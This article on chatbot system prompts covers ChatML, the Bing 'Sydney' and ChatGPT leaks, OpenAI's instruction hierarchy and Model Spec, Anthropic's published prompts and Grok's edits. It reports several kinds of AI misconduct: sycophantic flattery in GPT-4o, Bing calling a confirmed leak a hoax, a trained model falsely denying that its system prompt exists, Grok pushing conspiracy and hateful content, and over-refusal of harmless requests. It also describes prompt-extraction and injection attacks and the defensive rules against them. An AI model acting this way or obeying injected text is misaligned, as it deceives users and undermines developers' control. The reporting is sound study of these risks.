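# System prompts: developer instructions, leaks and published prompts

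## What a system prompt is, and the first leaks (2022 to early 2024)

A system prompt, or system message, is text that a company or developer places before a conversation with a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to set how the model behaves. It may give the model a name and a tone, list subjects to avoid, supply today's date or explain how to run a web search. Users normally do not see it. Since 2022, users have repeatedly got models to reproduce these prompts, and some companies now publish theirs. People disagree about whether the public should be able to read the instructions that shape such widely used products, and about how much those instructions control.

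### One string of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds an answer by predicting one token after another. In March 2023 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's models to outside developers, who could submit a list of messages, each with a role attached. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explains that software still turned this list into a single sequence of tokens, so the model did not receive separate messages like those in a chat window. Special tokens in the sequence mark where each message begins and ends, and whose it is. OpenAI named its format Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, and the format spread. PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate*, a documentation page for a machine-learning library, lists it as the default for models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

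Suppose a bicycle shop's website has an assistant with a two-line system prompt, "You are the assistant of Hill Street Cycles." and "Answer only questions about our bicycles, repairs and opening hours." A customer asks, "Can you fix an electric bike by Friday?" The model receives the system prompt and the question as one continuous string, with markers showing where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the system or the user. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's message, and the model continues from there until it produces a closing marker. If the model can look things up in the repair diary, the result is added to the same string as tool output, under its own marker. When the customer asks a second question, the shop's software sends everything again, including the system prompt. All of this must fit within a fixed limit. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language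 ChatML (Preview)* warned developers that the limit for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, was 4,096 tokens for input and answer together.

The two lines have an effect because OpenAI trained the model on text in this format, so it learned to treat words in the system position as instructions. Without that training, a model would treat the lines as more text to continue, even with the markers.

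The lines are hard to keep private because they sit in the same input as the customer's question, and the model can copy either into an answer just as easily. The website can keep them off the customer's screen, but the model still receives them. A third line could tell the model to keep the first two confidential, but it would work only as well as the model had been trained to follow such instructions.

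Microsoft also advised developers to stop users from typing the markers, because a customer who typed them could pass off their own words as the shop's. In its original description of ChatML, OpenAI wrote that labelling the source of each text gave the company a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" prompt injection (copied to GitHub by edwardzjl, 2023, in *openai's chat markup language*). Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source intended to replace the instructions a model already has.

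Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the shop can rewrite its two lines in minutes, and the next conversation will use the new ones.

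### From a long script to a system role

Before chat models existed, a prompt alone had to make a language model act as an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave a plain language model at the AI company Anthropic a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant. The model was built to continue documents, and it continued this one by behaving like the assistant. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before anyone designed a test, and had included no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The prompt improved results on the group's tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the improvement was greater for larger models. The long prompt typically made small models worse at other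 tasks, such as coding, but had almost no such effect on large ones.

The same researchers found a way to train a model to behave as if it had been given a prompt. A model given a long prompt *C* assigns the text that follows, *X*, the probability *P*(*X*|*C*). Askell and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assign *X* the same probability without the prompt, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between *P*(*X*|*C*) and the new model's predictions. This "context distillation" worked better than fine-tuning on the words of the prompt. Developers can therefore train a prompted behaviour into a model's weights, so that the behaviour no longer depends on a text that could be leaked or published. The group still expected prompting to have significant limits, because a model that imitates a script may imply that it has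 abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight.

By March 2023, a labelled slot called the "system" message had replaced the longer script. OpenAI's *GPT‑4*, which announced that month's new model, invited developers to use this message to describe the style and task they wanted. At first, the message had a weak effect. OpenAI said in the ChatML document that it had trained its models "only on a few system messages", so they gave much more weight to examples from the user. It suggested that developers whose system message had no effect try a user message instead. *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, an OpenAI guide from the same year, also said that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo generally gave less weight to the system message. The company's documentation, quoted by a user in the forum thread *The role of system prompts*, indicated that later models would be better trained in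 this respect.

GPT-4 also came with a caution that system messages were the easiest way to "jailbreak" it, or get it past OpenAI's own limits, so making the model follow system messages more closely also made it easier for developers to bypass those limits. OpenAI has since separated its own instructions from those of application builders, and its December 2025 rules distinguish root, system, developer and user levels, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco.

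### Sydney

Leaks began before the system role had a settled form. In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a user's text could override the instructions given to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection. The blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts of Notion AI, a note-taking application's assistant. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* recounts these events as background to a much bigger story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

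Microsoft presented a chat version of its Bing search engine on Tuesday 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. On Wednesday Kevin Liu, a Stanford computer science student on leave to work at an AI start-up, got Bing Chat to print the text that preceded the conversation, and posted screenshots. On Thursday Willison (2023) quoted its main rules in a blog post.

*These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*, by Warren in The Verge, printed a list of nearly forty rules for the chatbot. Most dealt with ordinary product behavior, such as making at most three searches per turn, suggesting the user's next message, and not including images because the chat box could not show them. Others barred the model from telling jokes that could hurt a group of people, writing poems or stories for influential politicians, activists or heads of state, and infringing the copyright in books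 and song lyrics. The alias "Sydney" appeared near the top, with an instruction not to disclose it. The last rule required the model to refuse if a user asked to see or change the rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

Bing Chat failed to keep its instructions secret when it printed both secrecy rules along with the rest, but it didn't fail every time. For Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023), reporters repeated Liu's questions and got different answers. When they asked about the code name, Bing declined to disclose it.

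The failed repetition also left room for doubt about the text. A language model can invent a convincing set of rules for itself, and a screenshot does not show whether it copied the words or made them up. The Decoder warned that the whole list might be hallucinated or out of date. People had also noticed an odd date in the list. Liu agreed that the date was odd but said the model kept producing similar text.

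On Thursday 9 February, Marvin von Hagen, another university student, obtained the same list by a different method, as Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reported. This was better evidence that the list was genuine, because two invented lists would be unlikely to share so many specific rules. Microsoft then told Business Insider that Sydney was an internal code name, which confirmed the alias but not the list. On 14 February Caitlin Roulston, the company's director of communications, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explained that Bing sends the model the user's text, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's word for the system prompt. The one sample line in that document, about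 communicating in the user's language of choice, is very close to a line in the leaked list.

Bing Chat's own statements about the leak were unreliable. For *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, Edwards (2023) had two people with access show Bing Chat the magazine's report of the leak. Its replies called the report false, the screenshot a fabrication and the affair a "hoax", although Microsoft had already confirmed that the list was real.

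Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito later tested von Hagen's kind of check on known prompts in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). They trained a second model to judge, from the agreement among several recovered texts, whether one of them was the real prompt. Its high-confidence judgements were right more than 90 per cent of the time for every model plotted in the paper except the small Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80 per cent. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the text was invented, but it cannot show that the text is complete or that the company still uses it.

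Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine prompt. According to its rules, Sydney's internal knowledge ended in 2021, and The Decoder inferred from this that Bing ran on GPT-3.5. Microsoft later said the model was GPT-4, whose knowledge also mostly ended in September 2021.

Liu's method had stopped working by Friday, but Liu soon found another. Bing Chat's behavior hurt Microsoft more that month. It argued with testers, and in a conversation that reached the front page of the *New York Times* it declared its love for the columnist Kevin Roose. Microsoft capped the length of conversations. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune (*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*) that Microsoft had tested a chat feature named Sydney in India from late 2020, and that a user there had complained of abusive replies in November 2022. Someone who had read only the leaked rules would not have expected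 this behavior, since the rules called for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". Edwards suggested that the requirement for "defensible" reasoning might have caused the arguing. Liu thought the personality might come from the prompt or from the training, and it was impossible to tell which from the text alone.

### ChatGPT's rules for pictures

ChatGPT's instructions came out with less drama, and users learned more about the product from them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) announced on 3 October 2023 that the company was adding the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. By the end of the month, Dustin Miller had posted a long prompt that governed how ChatGPT used DALL-E 3, and Willison (2023) had recovered it again in *Now add a walrus*.

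ChatGPT, it turned out, rewrote a user's request into captions, four by default, before sending it to the image generator. A list of policies required it to refuse pictures of politicians and to replace the name of any artist who had worked within the last 100 years with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. It also had to specify the descent and gender of every person shown, to counter the image model's biases, and to "silently modify" descriptions that hinted at a real person, even if the user had asked for no changes. Users could read a picture's caption by clicking on it, but they could not see the reasons for the rewriting.

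OpenAI had not confirmed the text when The Decoder published *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. The Decoder took it to be genuine because different accounts got identical wording. Willison had stronger evidence from the technical record of a conversation with ChatGPT, in which the messages to the image generator had the same fields for captions, size and random seed that the leaked prompt defined. Willison added that language models are very good at repeating earlier text, and knew of no leaked prompt that had so far proved false. The lack of known fakes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can expose a false leak only by comparing it with the original, which companies rarely released.

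Successive leaks also let readers see how the rules changed. In *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (2024), an article on the site of Carnegie Mellon's Tepper School of Business, Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben compared a text from December 2023 with one from 15 February 2024. The December version told ChatGPT to use all descents with equal probability. They calculated that, with five groups, this would make 20 of every 100 pictured doctors Black, whereas Black Americans are about 14 per cent of the population and 6 per cent of doctors. OpenAI had dropped the rule by January, and they could not establish why. They saw obvious effects in new pictures of scientists and basketball players, but showed only two pictures, which is weak evidence of how strongly the rule had worked. The February text put more emphasis on copyright. It told ChatGPT not to imitate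 artists whose latest work was created after 1912, depict copyrighted characters or discuss copyright policies with the user.

People outside OpenAI could argue over which of those percentages an image generator should aim for only because the prompts had leaked, and Conitzer and Leben favoured openness for that reason. They argued that outsiders can find faults in rules they can read, and that companies that see each other's safeguards have less reason to drop their own for fear of falling behind. They made an exception for instructions against helping with crime, because knowing the wording may help someone get round them. But secrecy is poor protection even for those instructions. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the prompts they tried on each of eleven models, so developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret.

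## Training models to put the system prompt first (2024)

In April 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that prompt extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaks all worked for the same reason, which was that language models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from a user or a third-party web page. Markers in the input showed where each message came from, but the models had not learned to use the source to decide which instruction to follow when two conflicted.

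### A ranking of sources

Wallace and colleagues compared such a model to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, which gives an operating system's core access to the whole machine. In their example, a user asks an email assistant for the latest email, which contains an order to forward the entire inbox to an outside address. The assistant obeys as if the user had given the order. Engineers dealt with similar problems in ordinary software by giving programs different privileges and by stopping databases from running user input as commands.

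The group proposed the same kind of ranking for models. The system message comes first, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool output, such as search results. In this paper, the system message comes from the application's developer.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict, so a model must recognise conflicts. Suppose a system message makes the model a car salesman. If a customer asks for the best family car in a certain price range, or asks it to speak Spanish, the request is "aligned" with the system message and the model should comply. If the customer tells it to become a gardening helper, or to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, the request is "misaligned". The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and keep doing its job if possible, and otherwise refuse.

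Wallace and colleagues also counted unrelated requests as misaligned, such as asking the salesman to explain the Navier–Stokes equation of fluid flow. Answering would harm nobody, and the model should decline only because the developer gave it a narrower job. The ranking therefore protects a developer's commercial choices as well as users' mailboxes.

### Building the training examples

The training data had to include lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow as well as ones that it should not, because a model that never followed an instruction ranked below the system message would resist every injection but be useless to its users.

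For aligned instructions, the group used a method it called context synthesis. A language model wrote a request with several parts, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", and split it into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers placed these parts at different levels, so the system message might contain "write a poem" and the user message the other two. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

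The researchers used a method called context ignorance to train the model to handle misaligned instructions. They had a language model write system messages containing rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages that tried to trick a model into breaking them. The target answer was the one the model would have given if it had never seen the trick. Sometimes the researchers instead sampled answers until a separate model call confirmed that one kept the rule. When the model could not sensibly proceed, for instance because the user's whole message tried to give it a persona without limits, they trained it to refuse.

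For applications that do only one job on a text, such as translating or summarising it, the group treated every instruction inside the text as misaligned. The system message in one example is a request for the main verbs in some sentences, and those sentences are an order to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The right answer is "are, output", the main verbs in the order.

The researchers collected these answers by context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had used to train a prompted behaviour into a model. The prompt contained extra instructions to treat any orders in the text as data. The researchers discarded cases where GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked anyway, and trained on the rest with the extra instructions removed.

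For web search, the researchers took existing examples of a model browsing and inserted instructions into the search results. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning to confuse the first, wrote these instructions. The researchers then trained the first model to give its original answer, as if the inserted instructions were absent.

Because a user may reasonably want to know what an assistant can do, the researchers trained the model to answer ordinary questions about its system prompt, such as whether it has a browser, but to refuse requests for the prompt's full text or for a secret in it, such as a password. To produce the refusals, they told a model to act as if it could not see its system message. In one resulting example, a user asks about the start of the chat and the model replies that the user's own message is the first. This is false, and the model could have kept its instructions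 confidential without denying that they exist.

### The test on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Wallace and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then with RLHF. Both versions received general training data, and one also received the hierarchy examples. The two did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and language, so the hierarchy examples had not made the model noticeably less capable.

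The version with the hierarchy examples did better on every main safety test. Its largest gain, 63 per cent, was in resistance to system prompt extraction. For this test the researchers used attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend prompts. They counted a leak when the model printed more than half of the individual words in a system prompt, so a model that revealed one important rule from a long prompt would still pass. Another test counted how often an attacker got the model to say "Access Granted" against the developer's wishes. In other tests, GPT-4 judged whether the model had followed an injected instruction or had refused an unreasonable one.

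The group deliberately left some kinds of attack out of the training data, including attempts to extract a password, instructions hidden in the results of tools other than the browser, and jailbreaks. Robustness to these attacks rose by up to 34 per cent. The password tests measured how often the model printed the password, and the jailbreak tests measured how often it refused an unsafe request.

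Wallace and colleagues took these results as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. The gain of over 30 per cent on jailbreaks is weak support for that, because the researchers put the jailbreak text in the system message, which the hierarchy ranks highest. A model that only deferred to rank would have obeyed it. The model may instead have learned a general distrust of text that looks like an attack.

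The researchers also tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. On most of these tests, the trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as often as the other version, but it did worse on two. One set consisted of innocent requests written to look like jailbreaks. The other consisted of basic questions about the system prompt, which the training made the model less willing to answer, although it was supposed to teach the model to answer them. The researchers had designed both sets to target likely weak spots, and they expected no noticeable loss in everyday use.

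Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also tried a much easier method than training. They wrote a system message that listed the sources of instructions in order of priority, told the model to disregard lower-priority instructions that conflicted with higher-priority ones, and asked it to keep the message confidential. The message protected the model far less than training did, although adding it to the trained model sometimes gave the best results.

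The comparison matters because a written ranking can settle a conflict only if the model already gives the system message priority, which the untrained model fails to do. The bicycle shop's line about confidentiality has the same weakness.

Training makes a model more likely to refuse a forbidden request but doesn't guarantee it, unlike a processor, which blocks a forbidden operation every time. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Their data covered only text, although images and audio can also carry instructions. They suggested building the ranking into the model's architecture, by representing the words from each level differently, and adding safeguards outside the model, such as asking the user to approve an action first. Their evidence came from OpenAI's own tests of a single model. From 2025, researchers gave newer models harder tests.

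### The ranking becomes written policy

A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* publicly presented the first draft of a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, Willison (2024) noted that the document served as guidance for RLHF, and that its rule giving a developer's message precedence over a user's was clearly related to prompt injection.

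The draft also changed the name of developers' "system" prompts to "developer" prompts and put "platform" prompts above them, as Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* explained. A developer message is therefore the application builder's text, such as the bicycle shop's two lines, and OpenAI's own instructions outrank it.

At first, some rules stood outside this order. The next major version, in February 2025, moved them inside the "chain of command", so that whoever wrote at the platform level could change the other rules, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had divided the company's authority into a root level, which even OpenAI's system messages cannot override, and a system level, which lets OpenAI vary the rules by product or by a user's age.

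| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The application's builder, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can replace the defaults |
| User | The person using the model, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; users and developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
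| Guideline | The Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text and the model's own messages | Does not apply, unless a higher level lends them authority |

Before answering, the model should gather every instruction in the Spec and the conversation. It should discard any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like a mistake, then follow the rest. A maths tutor whose developer allows only hints should keep giving hints when a pupil demands the full solution. The car salesman from the earlier example still may not sell a car for a dollar. There are also limits on what a developer can permit. If a developer lets a library's assistant print any book in full, the assistant must still decline, because a root rule protects authors' rights.

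The Spec is less strict about tool output than the 2024 training was. Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions it found while browsing, but under the Spec a user can give a page authority, for example by asking the model to carry out the steps on a company's internal wiki. If those steps include switching off two-factor authentication, the model should stop and ask.

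OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. This argument is weaker when users can't see the restrictions. OpenAI writes in the same document that users may not know about developer or system messages, and that developers may not know about the system messages OpenAI adds above their own.

### Rules and defaults

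Most of the Spec consists of defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts them with hard rules at the root and system levels, which neither users nor developers can change. For example, a user can override a default against abuse by asking for a good-natured roasting, but cannot override the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb.

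Some defaults are easier to override than others. A hint can change tone and style, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on an explicit instruction, because OpenAI wants any such change to be transparent. However, that instruction may come from a developer, in a message the user never sees. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. Outsiders can properly check that promise only if they can read the messages.

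The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". However, OpenAI moved one principle, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move but relayed an AI model's assessment that it changed little in practice. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

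Under new guidance, what a model infers about a user from memory and earlier chats may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one, according to the German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The bicycle shop's limit on topics would therefore still apply even if the model remembered that a customer liked to talk about cooking.

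OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and in March 2026 it gave several reasons. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting, and the same doubt applies to the 2024 jailbreak result.

### Anthropic's operators and users

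Anthropic set out its own scheme in January 2026, in *Claude's constitution*. In its announcement, Anthropic named three "principals": the company, the operators who build on its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude), and the users. The bicycle shop would be an operator, equivalent to a developer in OpenAI's scheme.

Operators and users direct Claude within limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic's specific guidelines, on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests, take priority over general helpfulness but must never conflict with the constitution. Within those limits, Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, according to a passage The Decoder quoted. The Decoder described the principals as parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, which suggests more room for judgement than OpenAI's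 numbered levels.

Mowshowitz drew a similar contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thought the October 2026 revision had, if anything, widened it. OpenAI also means its Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. A fixed order makes it easier for an outsider to tell when a model has broken a rule. Judgement may serve users better when an operator's instruction fits their situation badly, but its results are harder to predict from the text. Anthropic, too, warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and says it will be open about the differences, for instance in its system cards.

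## Published prompts, faulty edits and disclosure rules (August 2024 to 2026)

Until August 2024, most people who had read a commercial chatbot's system prompt had read a leaked copy. On 26 August, Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced that the company would publish the prompts behind its Claude apps, ITPro reported. The company would also log changes to them, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly explained a Claude prompt in detail that March.

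### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic first published three prompts, for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated 12 July 2024. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, picked out several instructions from the Sonnet prompt. Claude was to work through maths problems step by step, never open a reply with "Certainly", and give clear information on controversial topics without remarking that they were sensitive. It was also to respond as if it were "completely face blind" and never identify anyone from a photograph. Anyone who read the prompt could see that Anthropic had asked for this refusal, which users could easily have mistaken for a technical limit.

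The release covered the Claude website and phone apps, but not the API. If the bicycle shop used the API to build its assistant on Claude, its customers could not read the shop's own two-line prompt. They could read Anthropic's prompt for the website, but that prompt had no effect on their conversation.

Anthropic has kept the log going. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one of these pages, contains English prompts dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. In October, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic added a rule that Claude should answer questions about politicians of every side with the same effort and tone. It also told Claude not to give doses of children's medicines from memory. The November version adds guidance on helping people decide how to vote. Claude can name a candidate who fits the views they have described, but it does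 not fill out their ballot.

Outsiders can see which words changed between versions in a public collection of the prompts, which Willison (2026) described in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had gained a long section against reproducing lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Anthropic had also dropped its rules against encouraging people to rely on Claude or to keep talking to it. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, wondered whether those rules had made conversations end too abruptly or had lost the company users, but the edited text alone doesn't show whether either happened.

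### What the leaked versions add

A leaked prompt for Claude Opus 5, posted on 24 July 2026, reportedly ran to about 200,000 characters. Anthropic's published entry for that date has roughly 22,000. It covers Anthropic's products, refusals, child safety, tone, users' mental health, political balance and the model's knowledge cutoff. It has no instructions for using tools such as web search, memory or file creation. It names six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may insert during a conversation but doesn't give their wording.

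Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* had already contrasted Anthropic's short official text with a leak of the whole product prompt for Fable 5, which came out in June. Breunig compared that model's leaked prompt with the one for Fable 5.1 and found changes in the unpublished parts. The earlier prompt had a scale for web searches, from one for a single fact to as many as ten for deeper research. Anthropic replaced it with advice to use as many as the answer needed. It also specified that salaries, debts and account balances count as sensitive, but that Claude may store a person's rent or savings goals. Users have a clear interest in knowing what an assistant may remember about their money, but they can read this rule only in the leaked text.

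The leaked and official texts agree where they overlap. For instance, both include an instruction for Fable 5.1 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". This supports the leak's authenticity, but a forger could have copied the official sentences and invented the rest.

Willison found another sign of unpublished text. Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending an abusive conversation, although Anthropic had removed them from the published prompt. Asked about this, Claude said that further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model can invent such an explanation, as the Bing affair showed, but Anthropic has since confirmed that some prompt text is unpublished. The current version of Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search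 turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. An earlier copy of the page lacked this notice, so a reader could have taken the published text for the whole prompt.

### The edits to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing prompts after a scandal. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on Musk's social network, X. The bot then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), a picture of a dog and a request for a baseball player's statistics both set it off. When users complained, the bot apologised and went back to the subject. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the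 age of adversarial AI* reported.

After more than a day of silence, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A supposed text of the instruction, produced by Grok itself, also circulated. It told Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect it even in answers to unrelated questions, which would explain the reply about the dog. *Make The Prompt Public*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, warned that Grok might have made the text up.

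xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users found that Grok was ignoring sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said then that an employee had pushed through an unapproved change, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalled. A prompt is a tempting place for such interference because it works so quickly. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to make a model spread one person's ideology at short notice, but that a company could try to force it by changing the prompt.

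xAI promised three remedies in May, which IT-Online quoted. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter a prompt without review, since whoever made the May edit had got round the existing process. And it would have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock.

The new arrangements failed within two months. According to PolitiFact, xAI updated the public prompt over the weekend of 4 July, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI switched it off that afternoon.

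xAI attributed the behaviour to a software update rather than the weekend edit that many people blamed (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). Late on 7 July, an update to software that feeds the bot added old instructions to its input, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI's staff traced the behaviour to a few lines by removing instructions and testing the results. One line described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. With these lines in place, the bot repeated and reinforced hatred already in a thread.

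The timing fits xAI's account, because the worst posts came the day after the software update. But the weekend edit may still have contributed. xAI ran the tests itself, and it also removed the permission for political incorrectness from Grok 3's public prompt, as The Decoder noted, while keeping a version of it for the newer Grok 4.

Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone watching the repository on the night of 7 July would not have seen the instructions that xAI later blamed.

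The repository did help reporters study changes that xAI had made openly. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper combined old prompts with Grok's API to recreate earlier versions of the bot, then asked them 41 political questions. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted the bot's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Without these prompts, Grok gave much more neutral answers. The method works only if the published prompts are complete, so it could not have recreated the bot of 8 July from the repository alone.

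xAI no longer appears to keep the repository current. In SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a 2026 listing on a site that tracks software projects, it counts as inactive, with the last change six months earlier. xAI has meanwhile continued to release models, including Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, according to xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*.

### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, a few weeks before Grok's May episode, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot started praising almost anything users told it. The system prompt was only part of the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had rolled out a first fix. Willison obtained leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix and compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current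 system prompts*. The earlier one told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation.

Changing that line, which looks like an obvious cause, was not enough, and OpenAI withdrew the whole update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had adjusted the model's default personality and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, a longer account attributed the problem to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model's training. Returning to the earlier model took 24 hours.

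If OpenAI had published the prompt, outsiders could have questioned the line about tone from the first day, but they would still have known nothing about the reward signals. OpenAI's public rules didn't prevent the problem either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that the Model Spec has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

### Who publishes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed eight companies in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). In November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading chat products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Some of these companies release their models' weights, which lets anyone who hosts such a model write its system prompt, but the institute had noted in July that Meta and DeepSeek kept the prompts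 for their own services private.

By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. OpenAI is slightly more open about its coding tool, Codex, whose base instructions Willison quoted that month. As of December 2026, Anthropic is the only one of the eight with a demonstrably current log, but the log covers only part of what its apps send to the model.

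### Disclosure rules

Governments have begun to ask for system prompts, mostly for their own use. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A vendor may disclose its system prompt to the agency to reveal ideological judgements built into a model, but it can offer other documents instead, such as specifications or test results.

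The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a card describing the model or system, resources for users and a way for them to send feedback. The system prompt is not on that minimum list, but agencies may request it as further information. OMB advises them not to demand model weights or other sensitive technical data.

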